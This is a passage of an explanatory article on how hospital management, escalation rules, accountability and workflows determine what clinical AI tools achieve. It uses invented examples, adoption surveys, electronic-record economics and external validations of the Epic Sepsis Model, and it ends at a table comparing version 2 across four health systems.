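# How hospital management shapes what AI tools do: rules, responsibilities and workflows

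## What a hospital must add to an AI tool

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for two broad kinds of work. Predictive tools estimate how likely a patient is to have, for example, a dangerous infection, a fall or a missed appointment, and show this as a score or a warning. Generative tools write text, such as a draft of the doctor's note, a discharge summary or a reply to a patient's message. Predictive tools take most of their data from the electronic health record, the hospital's computer system for patient notes, orders and results.

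A warning about an infection helps a patient only if somebody reads it, goes to the bedside, judges it to be right and starts treatment sooner than they otherwise would have. Hospital managers decide most of what happens between the warning and the treatment, including who receives the warning, how fast that person must respond and who may overrule it. How much an AI tool achieves may therefore depend on these decisions as well as on the quality of the model, and their effects are often hard to separate.

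### One alert, from record to treatment

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It is an obvious target for prediction because it can kill within hours and its early signs have many harmless causes.

In an invented case, a woman of 70 is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At two in the morning, a nurse measures her pulse and blood pressure and types them into the record. The laboratory has just posted her blood count. The IT department maintains the link that carries both sets of data to the AI model, and if the link runs an hour behind, every later step is late too. The model, which an outside vendor built and trained on other hospitals' patients, calculates a score from the data. The score passes a threshold, and a warning appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse checks the patient, repeats the measurements, and can then either dismiss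 the warning or phone the physician on call. In this case the nurse phones, and the physician examines the patient, decides that sepsis is likely and orders antibiotics, which the nurse gives by drip.

Months earlier, a governance committee, the hospital group that approves, monitors, changes and withdraws AI tools, allowed this one onto the ward and agreed the warning threshold. A clinical owner, the named person responsible for the tool's continued safe use, worked out with the ward what the nurse should do when a warning appears. The clinical owner should also notice if the warnings later stop being useful.

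Hospitals must do much of this work themselves because nobody outside is obliged to do it. For *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) interviewed 89 people, most from large US health systems and their partners, about how hospitals adopt AI. They point out that hospitals have established ways to check other technologies, such as quality management systems for laboratory tests and "value analysis" teams that vet devices before purchase, but no settled equivalent for AI. Many algorithms that support clinical decisions may also fall outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and devices, because the law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device and because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine.

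### Four arrangements

Data governance means the rules on which data a tool may use, who checks their quality, who may see them and what a vendor may do with them. On the surgical ward, it covers routine but important details, such as whether nurses enter blood pressures when they take them or at the end of the shift. A model that performs well on tidy historical records can perform badly on live data from the same patients.

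An escalation protocol is a written rule saying who must be told of a warning, how soon, and who is told next if nobody responds. For example, if the nurse doesn't see the patient within fifteen minutes, the warning might go to the nurse in charge, and then to the physician. Without such a rule, a warning that arrives while the nurse is busy with another patient goes unanswered until the nurse is free.

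Accountability means that a person or body must explain a decision and bear its consequences. Legal liability is one form of it. A hospital must settle who is accountable when a nurse acts on a false warning or overrides a true one (decides not to follow the tool's output). It must also settle who is accountable for the tool itself. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, 2026) describes a large teaching hospital in Hebei, China, that introduced AI into three clinical pathways over 18 months. The hospital temporarily suspended one pathway because it was unclear who had the authority to approve updates. The account comes from the hospital's own staff and internal documents, and it has no data on whether patients did better. The same problem could arise elsewhere if a vendor releases a new version and no one at the hospital is responsible for approving or rejecting it.

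The last thing a hospital must add is a revised workflow, which sets out who does each step of a piece of work, in what order, and what they pass on to each other. If the nurse's round already fills the night, a new task has to replace an old one. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals treat AI as a change in how they deliver care rather than as a software purchase. It also recommends that, before launch, a hospital have evidence that each output leads to a clear clinical action and that the local workflow has room for it.

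Training is part of all four. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, compares clinicians who use AI tools to airline pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilot systems shifted the pilots' job from flying the aircraft to supervising a machine. At first, pilots made new kinds of error, such as missing warnings, trusting the system too much and losing manual skill. AHRQ therefore advises hospitals to teach staff when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. It also wants hospitals to ask vendors for known failure modes, add AI categories to their incident reports, and compare a tool's live performance with the vendor's figures.

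Putting rules into practice is harder than writing them down. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues from research on organisations that management's regulations take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, where habits and informal agreements matter more than formal rules. A written escalation protocol may therefore not show whether a hospital's nurses reach the bedside within fifteen minutes.

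### How to read a tool's accuracy

Evaluations of predictive tools use three measures. In an invented example, 1,000 patients pass through the ward and 50 develop sepsis. The tool flags 120 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, here 40 of 120, or 33%. Nurses experience positive predictive value much more directly than sensitivity, because it measures how often a trip to the bedside was warranted.

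AUC measures how well a model ranks patients who have a condition above those who do not. For sepsis, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Vendors like to quote AUC because it does not depend on the alert threshold. For the same reason, a hospital cannot use it alone to estimate how many alerts to expect.

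Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 patients develop it, the same tool would raise about 91 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 8 would be right, if it caught the same share of true cases and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients. The value would fall from 33% to 9% even though the model had not changed. This is one reason for local validation, which means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients before relying on it. A hospital can do part of this in a silent period, when the tool scores real patients but the staff treating them do not see the scores. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of sepsis prediction after abdominal surgery, lists what such a trial can check: whether data arrive in time, whether the technology is reliable, how well the tool fits the workflow, how much of a burden the alerts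 would be, and how accurate the tool is on live data. The trial cannot show how nurses will behave once they receive the alerts.

A flag that came too late to matter can also count as a success on all three measures. If 20 of the 40 correct flags appeared after a physician had ordered antibiotics, the tool gave useful notice in only 20 of 50 cases, or 40%, even though its sensitivity is still 80%.

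### Complementarity

Two changes are complements when each is worth more if the other is also made. Write B for the number of patients helped. A tool and a set of rules for using it are complements if

B(both) − B(neither) > [B(tool only) − B(neither)] + [B(rules only) − B(neither)]

The gain from making both changes is greater than the sum of the gains from making each alone. Economists developed this concept and have tested it on hospital computer systems.

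For an alert, a rough model of B is a chain of multiplications:

patients helped = cases × share flagged before staff already know × share of flags acted on in time × benefit of earlier treatment

The following numbers are invented. A hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year. One in ten patients treated earlier avoids serious harm, so the benefit is 0.1 per patient treated earlier. The hospital starts with a weak tool and loose rules, and can improve either.

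| Patients helped per year | Loose rules: staff act on 10% of flags in time | Strict rules: staff act on 60% of flags in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak tool: 10% of cases flagged early | 1 | 6 |
| Strong tool: 40% of cases flagged early | 4 | 24 |

Compared with doing neither (the top left cell), buying the strong tool alone helps 3 more patients, and tightening the rules around the weak tool helps 5 more. Doing both helps 23 more, while the separate gains add up to 8.

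A tool that flagged every case early would help only 10 patients a year if staff still acted on a tenth of its flags, and so would the weak tool if staff acted on every flag. A decent tool combined with a decent staff response would help more patients than either.

Multiplying the terms guarantees this result, so the arithmetic proves nothing about real hospitals. It also assumes that the terms move independently, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that. First, a hospital can raise the flagged share by lowering the threshold, but this produces more false alerts, and nurses learn to ignore alerts. If the flagged share rises from 40% to 50% while the share acted on falls from 60% to 40%, the hospital helps 20 patients instead of 24. Second, nurses on a very well-run ward may spot most cases themselves. If the strong tool therefore gives early notice in 15% of cases instead of 40%,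 it helps 9 patients under the strict rules. If the weak tool still helps 6, the strong one adds 3, the same as under loose rules, so the two changes are no longer complementary. With any share below 15%, they would be partial substitutes, because the strong tool would add less under strict rules than under loose ones. The formula also leaves out harm, such as giving antibiotics to people who don't need them or making other patients wait.

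Testing for complementarity requires results from all four cells of the table. A hospital that launches a new tool and a new response rule on the same day observes only the top left (neither change) and the bottom right (both changes). It can report that the result went from 1 to 24, but it can't tell how much of the difference came from the tool, the rule or their combination. Herrmann's chapter recommends that organisations optimise technology, staff skills and structure jointly, a design principle that resembles complementarity but doesn't measure it.

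### How many US hospitals use and test these tools

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the most recent national count, using an American Hospital Association survey from April to October 2025. In a sample of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country, 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative tools and 69% used predictive tools. The most common uses were AI note-taking during patient visits (73%) and predicting risks for inpatients (70%).

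ONC, the federal office for health information technology, put the previous year's figure for predictive AI at 71% in a data brief published in 2025. This does not mean that use fell, because the two figures were calculated differently. ONC counted only tools built into the electronic health record and left out hospitals that answered "don't know". Richwine and colleagues included tools outside the record and treated "don't know" as not using predictive AI.

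On testing, the best detailed figures are a year older. ONC reports them for hospitals that use predictive AI:

| Tested on the hospital's own data | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | not asked | 58% |

A model is biased if, for example, it raises false alarms more often for one racial group than for another. The 2023 column is close to the better-known numbers from Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* (2025). According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health's summary of that study, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These two figures probably also count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, in which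 case more hospitals did at least some testing. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports nearly the same rise between 2023 and 2024 as ONC does.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models carried out all three checks on most or all of their models in 2024, while 32.6% did not carry out any of the three that widely.

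In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% had tested for bias. Another 15% did not know whether they had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias, which leaves only about 3% and 5% that reported testing none. The Association asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's IT to fill in the form, so when a hospital did not report testing, it was mostly because that person did not know whether it had been done. 74% of hospitals also told ONC that several bodies or people were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, most often a dedicated committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). The survey does not show whether having several accountable parties is safer than having one, or just makes it easier for each to assume that another has checked.

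The percentages also don't measure how good the testing was. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely* (2026) covers interviews with 25 health system executives, 92% of whom said that their organisations evaluate outside vendors' tools before use. Some run formal test cases with the vendor, while others run a small pilot. Twenty-five executives are too few to generalise from, but their answers suggest that hospitals answering "yes" on a national form may have done very different kinds of testing.

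Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* (2025) reports from Nong's study that local testing was more common in hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to a larger system or had built their own models. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a system used predictive AI, against 37% of independent ones. Comparing hospitals that govern AI carefully with those that do not therefore also means comparing richer hospitals with poorer ones.

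The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) repeated the questions on testing and added a separate set for generative AI, though Richwine and colleagues' article does not give the answers. The survey's AI questions cover where tools come from, what hospitals use them for, who evaluates them and whether their users can see test results. It has no question on who must answer an alert, or how quickly.

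## Electronic health records: the same technology, different results

No survey yet collects enough data on hospitals' AI rules to test whether those rules and AI tools are complements. Better data exist on the earlier move from paper charts to electronic health records, because thousands of US hospitals made a similar change at different times over more than a decade.

Supporters expected health IT to cut US health spending by as much as $1 trillion over ten years, according to The Health Care Blog's *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (2012). But a review of the research had found no consistent evidence of savings.

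### Hospital costs after adoption

In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues (2014) tried to explain the gap by relating the adoption of electronic records to operating costs at thousands of US hospitals between 1996 and 2009. On average, costs rose slightly with adoption, as earlier work had found, but the results differed widely by location. In places with a lot of IT activity, costs rose at first but were below their old level after three years. Elsewhere, costs were still higher after six years.

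This is probably because a record system needs people who can install it, connect it to the laboratory and the pharmacy, and change it when it doesn't fit a ward's work. Their skills would then complement the software, and such people are easier to hire where many local employers use IT heavily.

Managers can learn only a limited amount from this result because they don't choose where their hospital is. The result is also more credible for that reason, since hospitals did not move to technology hubs as part of their plans to computerise. However, places with a lot of IT differ from others in more than their supply of IT workers. They may have richer hospitals or more competition between them, and either could affect costs. Operating costs also don't measure patients' health, and a hospital that spent more may have given better care.

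### Why costs can rise first

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes timing similar to that in the IT-rich places for technologies with uses across the economy, such as electricity, computers and AI. To benefit from such a technology, a firm must also train staff, redesign its processes and fix its software. Economists call the resulting skills, processes and software intangible assets because they are valuable but rarely appear on a balance sheet.

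In an invented example, 100 hospital staff treat 1,000 patients a month, or 10 each. During a changeover, they spend a tenth of their time on training and redesigning the work, so they treat 900 patients, or 9 each. Once the new workflow is running, they treat 1,100, or 11 each. Plotted over time, productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, forming roughly a J shape.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that part of such a dip is a measurement error. The standard calculation is

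productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

During the changeover, the hours staff spend on redesign count as labour, but the new workflow they are producing doesn't count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the workflow helps staff treat more patients, but it doesn't count as capital, so measured productivity grows too fast. The error disappears once the hospital's investment settles at a steady rate.

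Brynjolfsson and two fellow economists used stock prices to estimate the size of these hidden assets. When investors value a firm at much more than its measured assets, intangible assets may account for part of the difference. After adding the assets linked to research, software and hardware, the economists estimated that US productivity was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017. They found that AI's effects were still small but growing. The method doesn't work directly for non-profit hospitals, which have no share price.

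An early loss does not guarantee a later gain. Outside the IT-rich places, hospitals' costs had not come down after six years. A manager who attributes a new AI tool's poor results to the J-curve should therefore be able to say what the hospital is building and by when it should improve results.

### A technology that worked without a new job design

In *The Impact of Information Technology on Emergency Health Care Outcomes*, Athey and Stern (2002) came closer to testing complementarity directly. They studied emergency telephone systems in Pennsylvania from 1994 to 1996, when almost half of the state's 67 counties changed their technology. Many adopted Enhanced 911, which automatically matches a caller's number to an address. Some counties also redesigned the call-taker's job to include asking medical questions, giving instructions over the phone and deciding which ambulances to send first.

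Enhanced 911 raised the short-term survival of cardiac patients by about 1%, from 96.2%, which means that early deaths fell from 38 per 1,000 patients to about 28. The technology also reduced hospital charges. Athey and Stern tested whether it helped more when combined with the redesigned job. They found no significant interaction and concluded that the two were neither complements nor substitutes.

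The study covered so few counties that it could have missed a modest interaction. But the result may also be real, because an address on a screen is useful to any call-taker who can send an ambulance, with or without medical training. An AI tool whose output is equally easy to act on might also need little reorganisation.

### How economists score hospital management

The call-taker's job is one narrow part of organisation. In *Healthy Business?* (2017), Bloom, Lemos and colleagues tried to measure hospital management as a whole in nine countries. Their interviewers phoned senior clinical managers, such as the head nurse of a cardiology department, and scored 20 practices in operations, monitoring, targets and people management from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A hospital's overall score is the average of these 20 scores.

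The interviewers asked open questions, such as "Tell me how you track performance?", and kept asking until they could give a score. For monitoring, a hospital scores 1 if it tracks performance haphazardly with measures that don't show whether it is meeting its goals. It scores 5 if it tracks performance continuously and shares the results with all staff. The interviewers did not know how well the hospital performed, and the managers did not know that anyone was scoring them. In 70% of interviews, a colleague listened in and gave separate scores.

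US hospitals had the highest average management score, 3.0, and Indian hospitals the lowest, 1.9. A hospital whose score was one standard deviation higher had a death rate from heart attacks about 0.19 standard deviations lower. Among US hospitals, the standard deviation of that death rate is about 10% of its average, so this would mean a rate roughly 2% lower. The relationship held after the economists adjusted for hospital size, ownership, local income and many other factors. However, only 34% of eligible hospitals took part, and only 21% in the US.

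Hospitals closer to universities that taught both medicine and business also had better management and lower death rates. Being close to a university that taught only one of the two made no significant difference, so the pattern is probably not just a benefit of being in a university town. But Bloom and colleagues say they cannot demonstrate causation, because they could not separate the effect of these universities from the reasons for their locations.

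The analysis relates management to deaths and does not examine technology. It suggests that better management may save lives with whatever equipment a hospital has, but not that better management makes new equipment more valuable.

### AI in firms

The most detailed evidence on AI and management comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined two Census Bureau surveys, for 2017 and 2021, with performance data on tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI index was associated with 1.3% lower productivity. Their stocks of half-finished goods grew and they shed workers, so the losses were real and not mainly the measurement error that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Over the following years, the early adopters that survived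 grew faster on average, especially the younger ones.

Older plants lost the most productivity, and McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of that loss to the plants abandoning structured management practices that had worked well. The equivalent in a hospital might be a ward that stops its regular checks because a model now scores every patient.

Other studies of firms disagree about the size of the gains so far:

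| Study | Who or what it covers | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI* | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 89% report no effect on productivity over three years; the average gain is 0.29% |
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) | More than 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and US | AI raises labour productivity in EU firms by 4%, mostly in medium and large firms |
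| *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* | Nearly 750 corporate executives | Gains are positive, and largest in high-skill services and finance |
| *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) | Large listed US companies, 2016 to 2025 | Profitability is 1–3% lower in early adopters and about 6% higher in deep adopters, with no link to revenue per employee |

The S&P 500 figures look like another J-curve, but they compare companies at different stages of adoption. The most profitable companies may simply have been the ones able to take adoption furthest.

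None of these studies reports a separate result for hospitals. The closest evidence on hospital costs is much weaker and comes from a January 2026 workshop of senior leaders in health systems, federal agencies and other organisations. Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* reports that AI can reduce the administrative work of billing and of getting insurers' approval for treatment. But organisations reported more transactions and higher costs overall.

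### The selection problem

The main objection to most of this evidence is that well-run hospitals may both adopt more technology and have better results, without the technology causing any of the difference. Suppose 8% of heart attack patients die at 100 well-run hospitals, 12% die at 100 badly run ones of the same size, and a new tool has no effect. If 80 of the well-run hospitals and 20 of the badly run ones buy it, the death rate will be 8.8% among buyers and 11.2% among the rest, so the tool will appear to save 24 lives per 1,000 patients.

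Comparing well-run hospitals only with each other would reveal the mistake, since they lose 8% with or without the tool. But researchers can make such comparisons only for traits they have measured, and they rarely have good measures of staff skill or of how well a ward's nurses and physicians work together.

Selection can also make good management and a tool look like complements when they aren't. Well-run hospitals might buy the tool as part of an improvement programme that includes more nurses, while badly run hospitals buy it in a crisis and change nothing else. Deaths would then fall after adoption only in the well-run hospitals. It would look as if the tool worked when good management supported it, even if the extra nurses caused the entire drop. Good management and new technology often occur together, but this is also weak evidence that they are complements. Managers may adopt both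 because each makes the other more valuable, or because a rich hospital can afford both.

There is good evidence that adopters differ from non-adopters. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. In a survey of about 28,500 US factories, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that structured management and size both predicted AI use. Richwine and colleagues counted how many of seven kinds of predictive AI US hospitals used. After adjustment for size, ownership and several other traits, hospitals in a larger system used about 0.9 more kinds than independent ones, and customers of the leading record vendor used about 1.3 more than other hospitals. Athey and Stern (1998), in *The adoption and impact of advanced emergency response services*, showed that the spread of emergency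 phone systems also depended on a county's income and politics as well as its population.

### Which study designs help

Comparing adopters with non-adopters at a single point in time does little to correct for selection, however many measured traits the researchers adjust for. Following the same hospitals before and after adoption is better because it compares each hospital with itself, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as wealth or reputation. This design still fails if something else changes at the same time, for example if a new chief executive who buys a record system also replaces half the department heads.

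Economists often look instead for an instrument, something that affects whether an organisation adopts a technology but does not affect its results in any other way. The European study in the table used the adoption rates of similar US firms to predict which EU firms would adopt AI. This works only if nothing else the US and EU firms share, such as growing demand for their products, also raised productivity.

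An instrument also estimates the effect only for the organisations it influences. When McElheran and colleagues used one based on whether a lack of AI skills had held a plant back, the estimated productivity loss rose from about 1% to 44%. They interpret the larger figure as the loss at plants on the margin of adopting, not at the average plant. A plant short of AI skills may also be weak in other ways, which would make the instrument unreliable.

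In England, governments rarely close a hospital where their majority is small, so the number of competing hospitals in an area depends partly on voting margins. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2010) used these margins as an instrument to study whether competition affects how well hospitals are managed. This deals with selection for that question, but it can't show whether good management makes a technology more useful.

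Random assignment is the strongest remedy, but researchers would need to randomise both the tool and the rules to test complementarity. A trial that randomises only the tool measures its effect under the rules each ward already has. Randomising both would give each of the four combinations of tool and rules its own group of wards.

With four equal groups, such a trial needs about four times as many wards to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. A cheaper trial could randomise only the tool and compare its effect in wards that already had strict rules with its effect in wards that did not, but this reintroduces selection bias because the rules were not randomly assigned.

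### Where AI differs from record systems

Decision support, the part of a record system that warns physicians about, for example, dangerous drug combinations, is the closest link between electronic records and AI tools. Freedman, Lin and Prince (2015), in *Information Technology and Patient Health*, found that electronic records improved patient safety in hospitals through decision support, not through better coordination of care. This is encouraging for AI alerts, which are also meant to change a decision as someone makes it.

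Most of a record system, however, stores and delivers information. When it works, the nurse sees the blood pressure that a colleague typed in. A sepsis model, by contrast, can work as designed and still be wrong in two alerts out of three. Staff must therefore check its output, and somebody needs the authority to reject it. A shortage of IT skills may have limited what hospitals gained from record systems, but for AI the time and judgement of nurses and physicians could matter more.

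Moving from paper to electronic records changed the work of almost everyone in a hospital, while many AI tools are extra features of a record system the hospital already owns. The early dip may therefore be shallower with AI. But a hospital can also switch on such a feature without reorganising anything, which was hardly possible when replacing paper charts.

A hospital could reasonably wait three years for savings from a record system that it expected to keep for much longer. An AI vendor may replace its model several times in that period, and a model can become less accurate when the hospital's mix of patients changes. The hospital may therefore have to retest its tools and retrain its staff before it has recovered the cost of the first testing and training.

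## One commercial sepsis model in several hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the same commercial product, the Epic Sepsis Model, with different patients, alert thresholds and staff responses. The model is built into Epic Systems' electronic health record. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used that record, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

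### What the model computes

Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* cites government estimates that at least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and about 270,000 die of it. No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases afterwards from patient records. Under a common definition, Sepsis-3, the patient's organ function must have worsened by at least two points on a standard scale. Staff must also have suspected an infection, meaning they ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another fluid) and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore does not count as a case.

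Version 1 of the model, which Epic released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies facts from the record by weights and adds them up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis. Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age, pulse or use of antibiotics, and each b is a weight that Epic estimated from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses its own alert threshold.

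### Version 1 in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a University of Michigan study of 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 6,971 patients, or 18%. Only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

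Much of the gap in AUC comes from how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined a case of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used definitions closer to those of the government agencies that monitor sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

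Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway, either before onset or within three hours after it. An alert might have helped the other 183 most. They make up about one in every 38 patients the model flagged, with or without sepsis.

Suppose a nurse works three twelve-hour shifts a week and looks after five patients on each shift, and each patient stays four days. Counting only the first alert for each patient, the nurse would receive an alert about every three weeks. A correct alert would come once in almost six months, and an alert for a patient who would otherwise have had antibiotics late would come once in just over two years. Checking eight patients to find one case isn't much work at that pace, but the nurse would have little reason to believe an alert.

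Repeated alerts greatly increase the workload. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, staff who checked again at every score above 6 would examine 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis within four hours.

The study covered 319 days, so one person answering first alerts for the whole hospital would receive about 11 per twelve-hour shift, of which one or two would be correct. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take less than four hours.

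Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic made a similar point in its reply to the study. The company said that the low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check more patients, while ward nurses and physicians should have a higher one. This is reasonable advice, but at a higher threshold the model, which was already missing two in three cases, would have missed more.

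### An echo of physicians' suspicions

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether version 1 detected sepsis before the staff did. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, a period that includes the months when the pandemic caused a surge in alerts. It measured accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

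| Scores included | AUC | Cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. Physicians often order these when they suspect sepsis. Before any such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

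The likely reason is that the model's score partly reflects what physicians already suspect. When a physician suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order raises the score, and an alert then prompts the physician to consider sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria, so the model could often have used such clues. Some of the drop may also occur simply because the record holds less data early in a stay.

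An alert that comes after the physician already suspects sepsis may still help if it prompts somebody to give antibiotics sooner. Hours can pass between ordering a culture and giving the first dose.

### Version 1 in other hospitals

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments at Harris Health, Houston's public health system. The alert appeared in 5% of visits. It caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases that the researchers counted within a six-hour window, and 7.6% of alerts were right. The researchers also simulated an alert that fired at random, which caught 1.3% of cases and was right 0.4% of the time. The model was much better than chance but still too weak to rely on.

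Timing was the other problem. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Harris Health's way of delivering the alert may have contributed, because it was a pop-up that appeared only when staff opened the patient's chart. A high score for a patient in the waiting room could go unseen until someone opened the chart.

Patients differ between hospitals too. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that in very sick patients, sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems.

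### A pharmacist joins the response

The best evidence that version 1 could help patients comes from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland that serves many low-income patients. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a set of slides for a talk, describes two years of preparation. The emergency department had no standard team response to sepsis, and staff did not always know which patients to prioritize. A committee from emergency medicine, pharmacy, infectious disease, quality and informatics ran the model silently for nine months, during which the alert came before antibiotics 54% of the time.

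The committee also compared the model with simpler rules, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds points for abnormal vital signs. Among patients with a suspected infection, the model flagged 89.5% of those who later died or spent three days in intensive care, and left 68.4% of the others unflagged. The figures for NEWS were 76.5% and 52.7%, but they came from a different study with different patients, so the comparison is rough.

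Before the trial, MetroHealth trained its staff, brought pharmacists into sepsis care and standardised the response for all septic patients. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised patients between August and December 2019 by the last digit of their ID numbers. In one group, an alert put a flag on the department's tracking board and sent a message to a pharmacist, who reviewed the chart and spoke to the physician. If they suspected sepsis, the pharmacist hurried along the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids. In the other group, the computer recorded the alert but did not display it to anyone.

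| Result | Flag and pharmacist message (285 patients) | Hidden alert (313 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival to antibiotics, median | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Alert to antibiotic order, median | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Antibiotic order to administration, median | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Days alive and out of hospital, median | 24.1 | 22.5 |
| Died within 28 days | 6.0% | 9.9% |

Days alive and out of hospital are counted over 28 days. A patient who goes home after four days and later returns for two scores 22, and one who dies without leaving hospital scores zero. The difference in this measure and all three differences in timing were statistically significant, but the difference in deaths was not (p = 0.077). Antibiotic use was about the same in both groups, so the faster treatment did not come from giving antibiotics to more people.

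The improvement in outcomes is surprisingly large for antibiotics that arrived about 40 minutes sooner. Across the trial, time to antibiotics and days out of hospital were only weakly correlated (−0.18). Faster antibiotics may explain only part of the improvement, and chance may explain some of the rest, since the trial had only 598 patients.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist, because the first group had both and the second had neither. MetroHealth did not test the flag without a message to a pharmacist, or a pharmacist called by something other than the model, such as a simple rule based on vital signs. The same staff treated both groups, so if pharmacists gave flagged patients priority, the others may have waited longer than they would have without the trial.

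The time from order to administration is still useful evidence because it starts after the physician has decided to treat, so a better prediction cannot shorten it directly. Someone must have prepared or given the drug faster. Tarabichi told Cheney that pharmacists were well placed to do this, although the flag on the board may also have led nurses to work faster.

### Version 2: more accurate, with many false alerts

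Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally.

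| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

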